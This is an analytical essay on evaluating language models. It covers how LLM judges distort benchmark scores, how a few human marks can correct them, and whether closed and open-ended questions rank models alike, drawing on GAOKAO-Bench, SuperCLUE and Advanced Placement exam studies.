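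The researchers suggest that the judge did worse in the humanities because it had to decide whether a student's wording meant the same as a scoring point. One geography question asks how to protect ancient terraced fields that are open to tourists, and the criteria give all 10 points for any three of the listed measures. GPT-4-turbo gave ChatGPT's answer 3, 3, 2 and 2 points for four measures. The last 2 were for building car parks and toilets with sensible planning, which the judge counted as making new facilities blend in with the landscape. A stricter marker might have rejected that match. The answer would still have earned full marks for the other three measures, but regularly accepting loose matches would raise scores across the humanities.

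Both graders rank the five models in the same order, but the gaps between the models differ. In the sciences, GPT-4-0613's lead over ERNIE-Bot fell from 101 points to 80, and GPT-3.5-turbo's lead over ERNIE-Bot-turbo doubled from 26 to 52.

In the humanities, the judge raised totals by 39 points on average. Subtracting this shared leniency leaves errors from −17 to +11 points. In the sciences, the average change was only 1 point, but individual errors ranged from −13 to +14 points around that average. The judge's totals were therefore much closer to the teachers' in the sciences, but comparisons between those totals were no more accurate than in the humanities.

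The marking criteria helped the judge rank answers more as the teachers did. With the criteria, its rank correlation with the teachers rose from 0.820 to 0.854 for GPT-4-0613's answers, and from 0.820 to 0.845 and 0.803 to 0.825 for two other models' answers. The paper doesn't give totals without the criteria, so we can't tell whether they also made the judge less generous. The judge could reach a correlation of 0.854 and still give 43 unearned points, if the teachers were right. The paper doesn't report how closely the two teachers agreed with each other.

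### Equal and unequal errors

If a judge scored every open-ended answer 10 percentage points too high, every model's humanities total would rise by 40 points and the gaps between models would stay the same. A judge that only passes or fails answers can't add the same amount to every answer, because it can't give a correct answer more than a pass. If it is lenient, it raises a model's score only by passing wrong answers, so the increase depends on how many of the model's answers are wrong.

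*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The pass rate it reports is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

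Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 70% of one model's answers and 60% of another's. The corrected rates are 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, and 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. The judge's errors shrank the gap from 14 points to 10, mostly because the weaker model had more wrong answers that could be passed by mistake.

This correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for both models. Suppose instead that the first model writes unusually convincing wrong answers and the judge catches only half of them. With a specificity of 0.5, its observed 70% corresponds to a true rate of 0.2/0.4, or 50%. The first model is really 7 points behind, but the shared correction puts it 14 points ahead, which is even further from the truth than the uncorrected 10. (All these numbers are invented.)

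Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, for which the true scores were known. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses a version of *prediction-powered inference*. In its basic form, this method takes the judge's average mark and adds the average difference (human minus judge) on a small sample that both have marked.

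| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

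Gemma was ahead in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. It is 0 for a judge that flips a coin, and dividing by a number close to 0 magnifies every error. Even prediction-powered inference, which correctly put Gemma ahead, gave an interval that didn't include the true lead. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

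The mathematics result is in a way more worrying, because nothing looked wrong beforehand. The judge graded both models moderately well, and the difference between its error rates for the two could have been due to chance. Yet applying the same correction to both models still indicated with confidence that Qwen was ahead, when they were practically tied.

High agreement with people doesn't rule out such errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of a model's answers can still misstate the model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. When two models are compared, these errors can run in opposite directions, so only a gap of more than 30 points guarantees that the judge has ranked them correctly.

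Grading errors can even reverse the ranking. Suppose a judge marks yes/no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and every model gets right everything that the judge gets right. Better models then disagree with the judge more often, so they score lower. Real models don't fit this assumption exactly, but the order of ten leading models from 2024 also changed a lot when Llama 3 70B's answers replaced the real answer key for MMLU.

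A judge that is accurate overall can still distort a comparison. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and counted unsupported claims under different follow-up prompts. The automatic judge had an overall F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and both missed claims and false alarms lower the score. But it wrongly flagged between 3% and 33% of acceptable answers, depending on the prompt. In one comparison on 300 matched cases, a prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the judge, but by 2.3 according to the reference grader.

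Crayton compares prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to models. The error in the gap between two scores is the error in one score minus the error in the other. The evidence is limited because the reference grader was another LLM and, with 48 answers per prompt, the variation in false-alarm rates between prompts could be partly luck. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in those rates would take about 292 acceptable answers per prompt. A benchmark designer who wants to confirm that a judge treats two models alike would therefore need several hundred human-graded answers from each model.

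### Correcting a score with a few human marks

The same sample of human marks can correct the score and show how uncertain the correction is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes methods that estimate the judge's error rates, like the formula above, from methods such as prediction-powered inference that treat the judge's marks only as a useful signal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula and gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty from the choice of both test questions and human-marked answers.

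Suppose people mark a random 200 of the first model's answers, and the invented judge above marks those 200 and another 1,000. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, in percentage points, from the standard formulas.

| Method | Score | Interval with 1,000 more judge marks | Interval with unlimited judge marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | 70.0% | ±2.8 | ±0 |
| Correction formula | 71.4% | ±7.7 | ±6.6 |
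| The 200 human marks alone | 71.4% | ±6.3 | ±6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weighting | 71.4% | ±4.9 | ±4.5 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but as judge marks are added, that interval shrinks toward zero width around the wrong number. The correction formula removes the bias but is less precise than averaging the 200 human marks alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to make the formula more precise than human marks alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

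Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 human marks are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This case is favourable because their numbers give a corrected score of zero, and the interval can't extend below that. For the 71.4% model here, the formula gives an interval of ±5 points only with about 345 human marks, even if judge marks are unlimited.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) favors the refined versions of prediction-powered inference because they give narrower intervals. Lee and colleagues object that the method assumes the human-marked answers resemble the rest. If an unusual number of the marked answers are correct, the method's result will be biased, but the pass/fail formula still works as long as the judge's error rates are the same for marked and unmarked answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar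 tradeoff for continuous scores. Its method needs fewer human marks than the pass/fail formula, but the paper concedes that the formula is more robust when nobody can control which answers people marked.

For a benchmark, prediction-powered inference seems better than the formula if people can mark a random sample of each model's own answers. It also works directly with points, so it would suit GAOKAO-Bench. Teachers would mark some of a model's humanities answers, find that the judge was about 11% too generous, and subtract that from the judge's average. The formula is mainly useful for reusing an old set of human marks on a new model, but that is when its assumption of equal error rates is most likely to fail.

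### How much human marking a judge can save

Judge marks are cheap to collect, but even a large number of them does not make up for a small sample of human marks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that more judge marks reduce only the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, not the uncertainty about its errors. Both kinds of uncertainty affect the corrected score more when the judge hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which can happen even if it agrees with people most of the time.

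The number of human marks a judge can replace depends on the correlation between its marks and people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human marks are needed to match the precision of a larger, fully human study. If the squared correlation is 0.7, 65 human marks and 2,000 judge marks give the same precision as 200 human marks. With 400 judge marks, about 92 human marks are needed. However many answers the judge marks, the number of human marks needed can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60.

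GPT-4-turbo had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the teachers. Squaring that gives about 0.73, so a judge like that might save almost three-quarters of the teachers' work. GPT-5's marks for messages to employers had a correlation of only 0.17 with human raters, which squares to 0.03, so it would save almost none of their work. Both estimates are rough because the formula isn't meant for rank correlations.

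*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* gives the limit mentioned earlier, that a judge no more accurate than the model it marks can reduce the number of human marks needed by at most half. With the invented judge's marks added, 200 human marks on the 71% model are as informative as about 382 alone, close to the limit of 400. For a model that is right 90% of the time, they are only as informative as about 291. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving stayed below half except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

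The limit doesn't apply when marking is much easier than answering. GPT-4-turbo was given the standard answer and the scoring points, which is probably why it could have saved more than half of the human marking. A good reference answer or rubric therefore reduces both the judge's errors and the amount of human marking a benchmark needs.

Having people mark more of the answers where the judge is weakest also helps slightly. In Kim's example, the squared correlation is 0.8 for half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other half. The plan that needs the fewest human marks takes 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, for a total of 94. Spreading them evenly would take about 101.

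### Items, runs and graders

A model's score would also change with other questions, another attempt by the model, or another marking by the judge. In an invented example, a model's true performance varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, its attempts at the same question vary by 15, and the judge's repeated marks for the same answer vary by 10. With 100 questions, one attempt each and one mark per attempt, the variance of the average is

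(30² + 15² + 10²)/100 = 12.25,

which gives an interval of about ±6.9 points. Having the judge mark every answer five times narrows it only to ±6.6. Five attempts per question, each marked once, give ±6.1, and 500 questions give ±3.1. If this part has half the weight in a combined score, the ±6.9 becomes about ±3.4 on the total, before adding the closed part's own uncertainty.

These intervals treat the questions as a sample from many similar ones. Someone who cares only about these 100 questions can leave out the first term, which narrows the interval from ±6.9 to ±3.5. Both intervals are legitimate but measure different things, which is why Fiedler asks authors to say what randomness an interval covers. When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should also calculate the interval from the difference in their scores on each question, because a hard question tends to lower both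 scores.

None of these intervals covers the choice of judge or its systematic errors.

### A new judge makes a new measure

In the humanities, teachers gave 485 points to GPT-4-0314 and 480 to GPT-4-0613, while the judge gave 523 to GPT-4-0613. If one lab had published the teachers' score for GPT-4-0314 and another had published the judge's score for GPT-4-0613, GPT-4-0613 would have seemed 38 points better. Switching from one LLM judge to another has the same kind of effect, though usually a smaller one.

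On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index, which uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the new grader for three tests. That model replaced GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3 235B on AA-LCR and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on AA-Omniscience. Most models' totals moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. Muse Spark 1.2's total changed the most, rising 2.7 points.

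The three tests had 30% of the weight in version 4.1, so if the new grader caused the whole 2.7-point rise, Muse Spark's scores on them must have gone up by 9 points on average. The same release also updated the tasks in τ³-Banking and fixed errors in how that test was graded, so the effect of the new grader by itself is unknown. Still, scores could change this much on tests where the grader has a fairly narrow job, such as comparing an answer with a key, and a new judge for essays has more room to differ from the old one.

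Artificial Analysis sensibly gave the change a version number and updated all its published results. The company says it chose the new grader for its strong agreement with human judgement, but the announcement doesn't include the figures. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models behind their online services without announcing it, so a grader can change while its name stays the same.

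Benchmark maintainers can detect this by keeping a set of human-marked answers and having the judge mark them again from time to time. Fiedler notes that the same set can test a replacement judge without new human marking. The set becomes less useful as models improve, because a judge that handles old models' mistakes well may miss the subtler mistakes of new ones. Crayton would validate the comparison again after any change to the judge, its prompt, the marking scheme or the set of models.

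### What a report must state

Fiedler, Crayton, and Norman and colleagues each propose a checklist for reporting judge-based results. For a reader to be able to check the total of a mixed benchmark, the report needs to state:

- the version of the question set, the number of items of each kind, and any items that the designers removed or corrected;
- each model's score on each part, with the weights and any conversion of scales, so that the reader can recompute the total;
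- how the program reads closed answers, and what happens to an answer that it can't read;
- the judge's exact version and settings, the date of marking, the full prompt and rubric, and whether the judge saw a reference answer;
- how many answers people marked for each model, how the researchers chose them, and how closely the human graders agreed after allowing for chance;
- the judge's errors for each model separately, as sensitivity and specificity for pass/fail marks or as an average difference for points;
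- whether the scores are raw or corrected, by what method, and whether the correction assumes the same error rates for every model;
- an interval for each total and for the gaps that the report draws conclusions from, with the sources of uncertainty it covers;
- for pairwise grading, how often the judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

Publishing the answers and individual marks would also let other people re-mark the answers with their own judge. GAOKAO-Bench's tables are enough to reproduce the teachers' totals, but the paper gives no intervals. It also doesn't break down the judge's marks by subject, so readers can't tell which humanities subjects produced GPT-4-0613's extra 43 points.

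## Whether the two kinds of question measure the same ability

Even perfectly accurate marks wouldn't show whether closed and open-ended questions measure the same ability. If they do, closed questions can replace many of the expensive open-ended ones, and adding the marks loses little. If they don't, the total is an average of two abilities, and its meaning depends on how much weight each part gets. The usual check is whether models that do well on one part also do well on the other.

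### The same questions in two forms

SuperCLUE, from 2023, asked the same questions in both forms. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a four-choice version of each of their 300 single-turn open questions, and teams of three people checked these versions in three rounds. The closed score is a model's accuracy on the four-choice versions. The open score is the share of questions on which GPT-4 judged the model's answer better than ChatGPT's or tied with it. Some models also have a win-or-tie rate based on about 9,900 votes by users of a public site. The first eight models in the table are Chinese, and all scores are percentages.

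| Model | Closed | Open, single-turn | Open, multi-turn | Users' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 60.7 | 65.3 | 47.3 | 86.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 85.6 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 57.2 | 51.2 | 30.1 | 82.8 |
| Wenxin Yiyan | 56.7 | 57.1 | 41.7 | – |
| Ziya-13B | 56.7 | 29.1 | 14.1 | 72.5 |
| 360 Brain | 56.4 | 28.9 | 18.4 | – |
| SparkDesk | 55.7 | 59.5 | 32.6 | – |
| MOSS | 41.0 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 69.0 |
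| GPT-4 | 70.7 | 94.5 | 94.9 | – |
| Claude-instant | 64.3 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 86.0 |
| RWKV-world-7B | 19.7 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 80.2 |

Across the eight Chinese models, the rank correlation between closed and single-turn open scores was 0.515 (p = 0.19). If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance 19% of the time. Seven of the eight models scored between 55% and 61% on the closed questions, but their single-turn open scores ranged from 29% to 65%. Xu and colleagues concluded that closed questions can't fully reflect how well a model handles open ones.

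That may be true, but this result is poor evidence for it. A correlation can fail to reach significance because there are too few models. With eight models, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the same scores was 0.55, with a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.91. Most of the disagreement also comes from one model, SparkDesk, which came seventh on the closed questions and second on the open ones. Without it, the rank correlation rises to 0.81.

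The two forms also differed in how much the model could write. The sample prompt for closed questions allows only a letter as the reply, which leaves no room for working. SparkDesk chose the right option on 7 of the 30 calculation questions, about as many as blind guessing would get. On the open versions, it beat or tied with ChatGPT 82% of the time. Being able to write out the calculation probably helped, as did the scoring rule, which counts a tie as a success even if both answers are wrong.

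### Noisy marks and a narrow range of models

Two tests of exactly the same ability won't correlate perfectly if their marks contain random errors. Unrelated errors widen the spread of each set of scores but add nothing to what the two sets have in common, so they lower the correlation. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without them:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(*r*ₓ*r*ᵧ),

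where *r* is the observed correlation and *r*ₓ and *r*ᵧ are the reliability coefficients of the two tests. Suppose that the closed part of a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9, the open-ended part 0.6, and the observed correlation is 0.66 (these numbers are invented). The corrected correlation is 0.66/√(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.90. With these reliabilities, even two tests of a single ability would have an observed correlation of only about 0.73.

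The accuracy of the correction depends on the reliability coefficients. If an evaluator estimates the reliability of the open-ended part by having a judge mark the same answers twice, the estimate leaves out the error that comes from the choice of questions, so it will be too high and the corrected correlation too low. The formula also counts a judge's consistent preference for bullet points as part of the ability. If the open-ended and closed-answer parts share an error, for example because a program cuts off long replies in both, the corrected correlation will be too high.

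Correlations are also lower when the models' true scores are close together, because random error then accounts for more of the variation in measured scores. Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the standard deviation of the models' true scores is 10 points, the test's reliability is 10²/(10² + 3²), or 0.92. If it is only 2 points, the same test's reliability is 2²/(2² + 3²), or 0.31.

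Six of the eight Chinese models in SuperCLUE have closed scores within 2 points of one another, a difference of six questions out of 300, so a different set of 300 questions could easily have changed their order. Adding the other three models in the table raises the rank correlation between the closed and open-ended scores from 0.52 to 0.82. The two tests still disagree just as much about the order of the original eight, and the correlation rises because GPT-4 and Claude-instant come first and second on both tests and RWKV comes last on both.

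A sample that ranges from tiny models to the largest ones can also be misleading, because almost any two tests will correlate across it, even if they measure different abilities that both improve with size. So neither 0.52 nor 0.82 is the "true" correlation between SuperCLUE's closed and open questions. Someone choosing between five leading models needs to know the correlation among leading models, which is the hardest to measure.

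### A mix fitted to five models

Xu and colleagues also looked for the mix of scores that best matched users' votes. The closed score alone correlated with the votes at 0.80, and the multi-turn open score at 0.90. A mix of 49% closed and 51% multi-turn open reached 0.94, which they took as evidence that the two kinds of question complement each other.

The paper doesn't state how many models went into this calculation, but there must have been five. It marks a correlation of 0.8985 as significant at the 5% level and one of 0.8747 as not significant, and the threshold is about 0.95 for four models, 0.88 for five and 0.81 for six. Calculating the correlations from the five Chinese models with users' votes also gives the published values.

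With so few models, the best weights depend heavily on which ones are included. Claude-instant and RWKV also have users' votes, and adding them changes the result completely:

| Models | Best weight for the closed score |
|---|---|
| The five Chinese models | 49% |
| The same five and Claude-instant | 79% |
| The same five, Claude-instant and RWKV | 0% |

RWKV affects the correlations so much because it came last on every test but did well in users' votes. Its closed score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to give a readable answer letter. With all seven models included, the correlation with users' votes falls to 0.40 for the closed score and 0.69 for the multi-turn open score.

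The improvement from 0.90 to 0.94 is also too small to mean much with five models. If we replaced the closed scores with random numbers and chose the best positive weight for them, the match would improve by at least this much about 19% of the time. Closed questions may well add something to open ones, but a designer shouldn't copy the 49:51 split.

Samples this small are still common. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared people's judgements with standard benchmarks using four Llama 2 models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared its ranking of five models with four other rankings, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.60 for an arena based on users' votes, 0.40 and 0.20 for two closed tests of academic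 knowledge, and 0.00 for a web-browsing test. Five models form only ten pairs, so one pair changing order moves τ by 0.20. The paper sensibly calls these values "descriptive rather than significant".

### What essays add to human exams

Researchers in educational testing can study the same question with thousands of students. Lukhele and colleagues found that the written sections of two Advanced Placement exams added little information. More surprisingly, they found that when students could choose which written questions to answer, scoring their choices alone gave almost as much information as scoring their answers.

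Students' choice of essay question can predict their results well, although choosing a question is a different skill from writing the essay. A simple measure can therefore be a good predictor without testing what the examiners care about. Likewise, a multiple-choice section that ranks candidates almost as well as an essay doesn't necessarily measure their ability to build an argument.

*Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* (Wang, Drasgow and Liu, 2016) examined ten Advanced Placement exam papers, most with answers from 20,000 students. The correlation between the multiple-choice and written sections, corrected for unreliable marks, ranged from 0.77 in English Literature to 0.96 in Physics B. The two formats were practically interchangeable for ranking physics students, but in literature they shared only about 59% of their variance (0.77²), so the written section measured something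 that the multiple-choice section largely did not.

The researchers then tested how much this matters for a student's final grade. They fitted a model with one general ability and a separate ability for each format, and used it to simulate 10,000 students with known true grades. They estimated those grades with the same model and with a simpler one that assumes a single ability. The table shows how often each model gave the right grade on the five-point scale.

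| Exam | Corrected correlation | Single ability | Separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Literature, 2010 | 0.78 | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| English Language, 2009 | 0.81 | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| European History, 2009 | 0.92 | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Physics B, 2008 | 0.96 | 76.7% | 77.1% |

In the simulation, ignoring the difference between formats never worsened the results by as much as 5 percentage points. But this finding applies to the total score, and multiple choice carried about 65% of the available points. Each exam had 55 multiple-choice questions and only three written ones, and Wang and colleagues expect a larger effect with more written questions. Even when the error in the overall grade is small, the error in judging whether a particular student can write may be large.

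### Whether models resemble students

The exam results may not apply to language models. Students usually learn to recall facts and write about them in the same classes, so the two abilities tend to develop together. But a developer can train a model for one and neglect the other.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this directly by training copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in eight ways. In one version, a program rewarded correct final answers to 5,000 mathematics problems. In another, the model answered 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its answers. The first two tests in the table, mathematics and programming, are closed, and an LLM judge marked the other two.

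| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rewarded for correct answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, rewarded for preferred answers | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The two trained models score almost the same on the closed tests but 15 and 31 points apart on the open-ended ones. The gap on Arena-Hard was still 14 points after adjusting for answer length and formatting, so those don't explain it. However, the reward model and the LLM judge may share biases that people don't have, so part of the gain may come from fitting the judge's biases.

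The abilities aren't fully separate either. Training on chat raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also raised the open-ended scores, but by less.

A correlation would be a poor summary of this experiment because it depends heavily on whether the untrained model is included. The correlation between MATH500 and Arena-Hard scores is only 0.21 across the eight trained versions, but 0.89 with the untrained model added. The more useful finding is that a developer can raise one score while leaving the other almost unchanged. As Yin and colleagues point out, companies often train their models for both, so commercial models may differ less in this way.

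Studies of many models usually find that one general ability explains most of the differences between the models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies. One found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The other found three separate factors among 29 models, and the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The apparent general ability may therefore partly reflect that bigger models do better at most things.

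A general factor among closed tests is little evidence of how well models write essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variance in scores among 19 models, but all five tests in that analysis have answers that a program can check. Even scores on closed tests don't always correlate with each other. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, though this figure may come from as few as five models.

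### Recent rankings on closed and open-ended tests

How well open-ended and closed rankings agree depends a lot on the open-ended test. According to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), MMLU-Pro scores correlate at 0.87 with Arena's creative-writing ratings, which come from users' votes. They correlate at only 0.47 with scores on another creative-writing benchmark, which measures how well a story uses required characters and objects.

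Open-ended tests also often rank models differently from one another. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) compared writing benchmarks with the same Arena creative-writing ranking. Kendall's τ was 0.37 for Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts and 0.16 for Alpaca. For normally distributed scores, these values correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.55 and 0.25. MMLU-Pro therefore seems to predict Arena's creative-writing ratings better than some writing tests do, although the two papers may not have tested the same models. Open-ended tests probably don't all measure the same ability.

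How answers are graded may matter as much as the task. *TRUEBench* (2025) grades replies to office-style requests as pass or fail. Its model ranking had correlations above 0.9 with the closed-answer tests GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but only 0.74 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. An open-ended benchmark with strict requirements can therefore rank models more like closed-answer tests do than like users do.

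Formatting, length and language may not explain why users' votes and other benchmarks rank models differently. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) adjusted the votes from a French chatbot arena for these three features. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the new rankings measured capability any better. The disagreement may therefore reflect qualities that users value and the other benchmarks don't test, or aspects of style that the researchers didn't measure.

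Leading models are often so close that their order means little. *LivingArena* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 first on MMLU-Pro with 94.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 92.4%. In Chatbot Arena in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was first and GPT-5.5 fifth, but they were 24 Elo points apart. With that gap, users would prefer Claude's answer only about 53% of the time, counting a draw as half.

One kind of question can also be much harder for models without changing their ranking. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots the same news questions with and without five answer options. Average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% without the options, but the order of the chatbots stayed the same. Removing the options therefore doesn't always change a ranking, though it did for some models in the answer-matching study. The questions had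 short factual answers that a judge could compare with a key, so both versions were closed and the result isn't evidence about essays.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they think there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, while AI has progressed rapidly on research tasks with easily verified results. If they are right, a benchmark made only of verifiable tasks will overstate what AI can do. But one set of rejected papers can't show that the gap is growing, and the same model could be best at both kinds of task even if the gap is very large.

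*R2-Write* (2026) gives more direct evidence that progress can be uneven. It compared reasoning models with versions that answer without extended reasoning, and found that reasoning helped much less on two writing benchmarks than on mathematics. We can't say exactly how much less, because points on a writing scale aren't equivalent to points on a mathematics test. Still, if developers improve their models mainly through reasoning, closed-answer scores could rise faster than writing scores, and a combined score would hide the difference.

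### Equal totals and opposite profiles

Suppose two invented models take a benchmark that gives its two parts equal weight:

| Model | Closed | Open-ended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Q | 50 | 90 | 70 |

A company that wants to extract dates from invoices should probably choose P, and one that wants to answer customers' complaints should choose Q, but the two models have the same total. If the closed part had 60% of the weight, P would lead by 74 to 66, and if it had 40%, Q would lead by the same margin. A company that can send each task to a different model would do best to use both, scoring 90 on each part. Xu and colleagues made a similar suggestion about MiniMax and ChatGLM2-6B, which were strong in different categories.

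Real profiles are usually less extreme. In LLMEval-2, NewBing and MiniMax finished within 0.2 points of each other, although NewBing was 8 points ahead on closed items and MiniMax 6 points ahead on open-ended ones. How large such differences are likely to be depends on the correlation between the two parts. If both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of

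10 × √(2(1 − *c*)),

where *c* is the correlation. This is 10 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 4.5 points for a correlation of 0.9. At 0.9, the total is a fairly good guide to both parts. At 0.5, two models with the same total can easily differ by 10 points or more on each part, in opposite directions.

A total also doesn't show whether one of its parts is unreliable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that strong results on verifiable tasks can hide noisy rankings on tasks with many acceptable answers. Its proof assumes that a program compares each output with one randomly chosen reference answer. A good rubric is a better method, but the concern also applies to noisy judges. Q's 90 on the open-ended part might be much less certain than P's 90 on the closed part.

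A combined score can still be useful to someone whose mix of tasks roughly matches the benchmark's weights, if a point on one part is worth about as much to them as a point on the other. It can also help make a rough shortlist from a large group of models, if the two parts correlate strongly within that group. A model that leads on both parts also leads on the combined score, whatever the weights are.

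The total is not enough to choose a model for one kind of task, or for a job that requires a minimum standard on both kinds. A hospital that wanted at least 60 on each part would have to reject both P and Q, although each has a total of 70. The total also can't show what has improved in a new version of a model. If Q's closed score rose by 10 points and its open-ended score fell by 10, its total would still be 70.
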